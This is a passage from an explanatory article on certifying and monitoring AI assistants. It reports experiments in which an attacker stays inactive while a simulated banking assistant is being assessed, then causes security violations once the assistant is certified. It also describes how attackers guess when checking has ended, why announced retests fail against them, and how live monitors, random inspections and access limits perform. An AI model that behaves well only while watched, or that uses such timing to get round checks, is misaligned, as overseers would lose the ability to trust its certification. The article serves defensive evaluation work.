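- The attacker still has access after certification.

Singh tested the idea on a simulated banking assistant. In 48 assessments with the attacker inactive, the assistant always earned its certificate. Singh then continued each run for four tasks with the attacker active and, separately, for four tasks with it inactive. Security violations occurred in 96 of 192 tasks with the attacker active and in none of 191 with it inactive. The assistant ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, so the 50% rate is weak evidence about current products. The experiment does show that passing the assessment gave the assistant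 no protection once the attacker became active.

Keeping the certificate secret helps less than one might expect. In another experiment, an AI attacker saw only a hint before each task, and the hint was right 80% of the time. On average, the attacker put the chance that the assessment was over at 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. Attackers with these hints caused 2.07 violations per run, compared with 1.41 for attackers given random hints.

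### Which kinds of continued checking help?

Singh's limit still applies to announced retests if the attacker can stay inactive during each one. Suppose the certifier divides its 200 inspected trials into four scheduled blocks of 50. The attacker waits through all four and has 800 unchecked trials left, so the expected number of events is still 40. A schedule that works well against ordinary jailbreakers, who have no reason to wait for a certificate, can fail completely against this attacker.

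If a monitor watches the live system and can stop it, we no longer have to assume that nobody can revoke the certificate. Singh's monitor uses an allowed rate of violations and continually compares that rate with a range of higher ones. When the evidence for a higher rate is strong enough, the monitor shuts the system down permanently. In the example above, suppose the allowed rate is 1%, the attacker causes violations in 5% of trials, and the monitor has at most a 5% chance of stopping a system that stays within the allowed rate. The monitor would typically stop the attacked system after roughly 150 trials and seven or eight violations, instead of 40.

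That is an estimate for a typical run, and Singh's proven guarantee is much looser. The proven limit on extra violations grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, so it becomes more useful in long deployments with frequent violations. In this example the limit is about 118, more than the attacker could expect to cause with no monitor.

In a live trial of 24 tasks per run, the monitor cut the average number of violations from 12.00 to 3.81, even though the attacker knew its rule and could see its current reading. It stopped 45 of the 48 attacked runs and none of the 48 unattacked ones. Part of the reduction came from completing fewer tasks. The average run completed only 12.21, which would have produced about six violations at the original rate.

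Permanently stopping a system disrupts the people who depend on it. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, describe an alternative for vehicles and robots. When a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, the system switches to a simpler controller that engineers have already verified as safe. For a chatbot or office agent, the equivalent might be to withdraw its access to risky tools.

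The monitor must also observe and correctly record what happened. If it could inspect only one trial in ten, chosen at random, it would need roughly 1,500 trials to reach the same conclusion, and the attacker would have finished long before then. Random inspections still help against more frequent attacks, but they are no better than announced tests if the attacker can tell them apart from ordinary work.

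A developer can also remove the attacker's access, for example by keeping text from outside sources away from the part of an agent that makes payments, or by requiring a person to approve each payment. These limits work whether or not the attacker knows about the certificate. They are also easier to check, because an auditor doesn't need to predict how the model will behave to confirm that a payment is impossible.

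For the most serious harms, limits of this kind matter more than monitoring. A monitor that stops a system only after seven violations is useful when the violations are mistaken refunds, but it would stop the system far too late if the first violation helped someone build a biological weapon.
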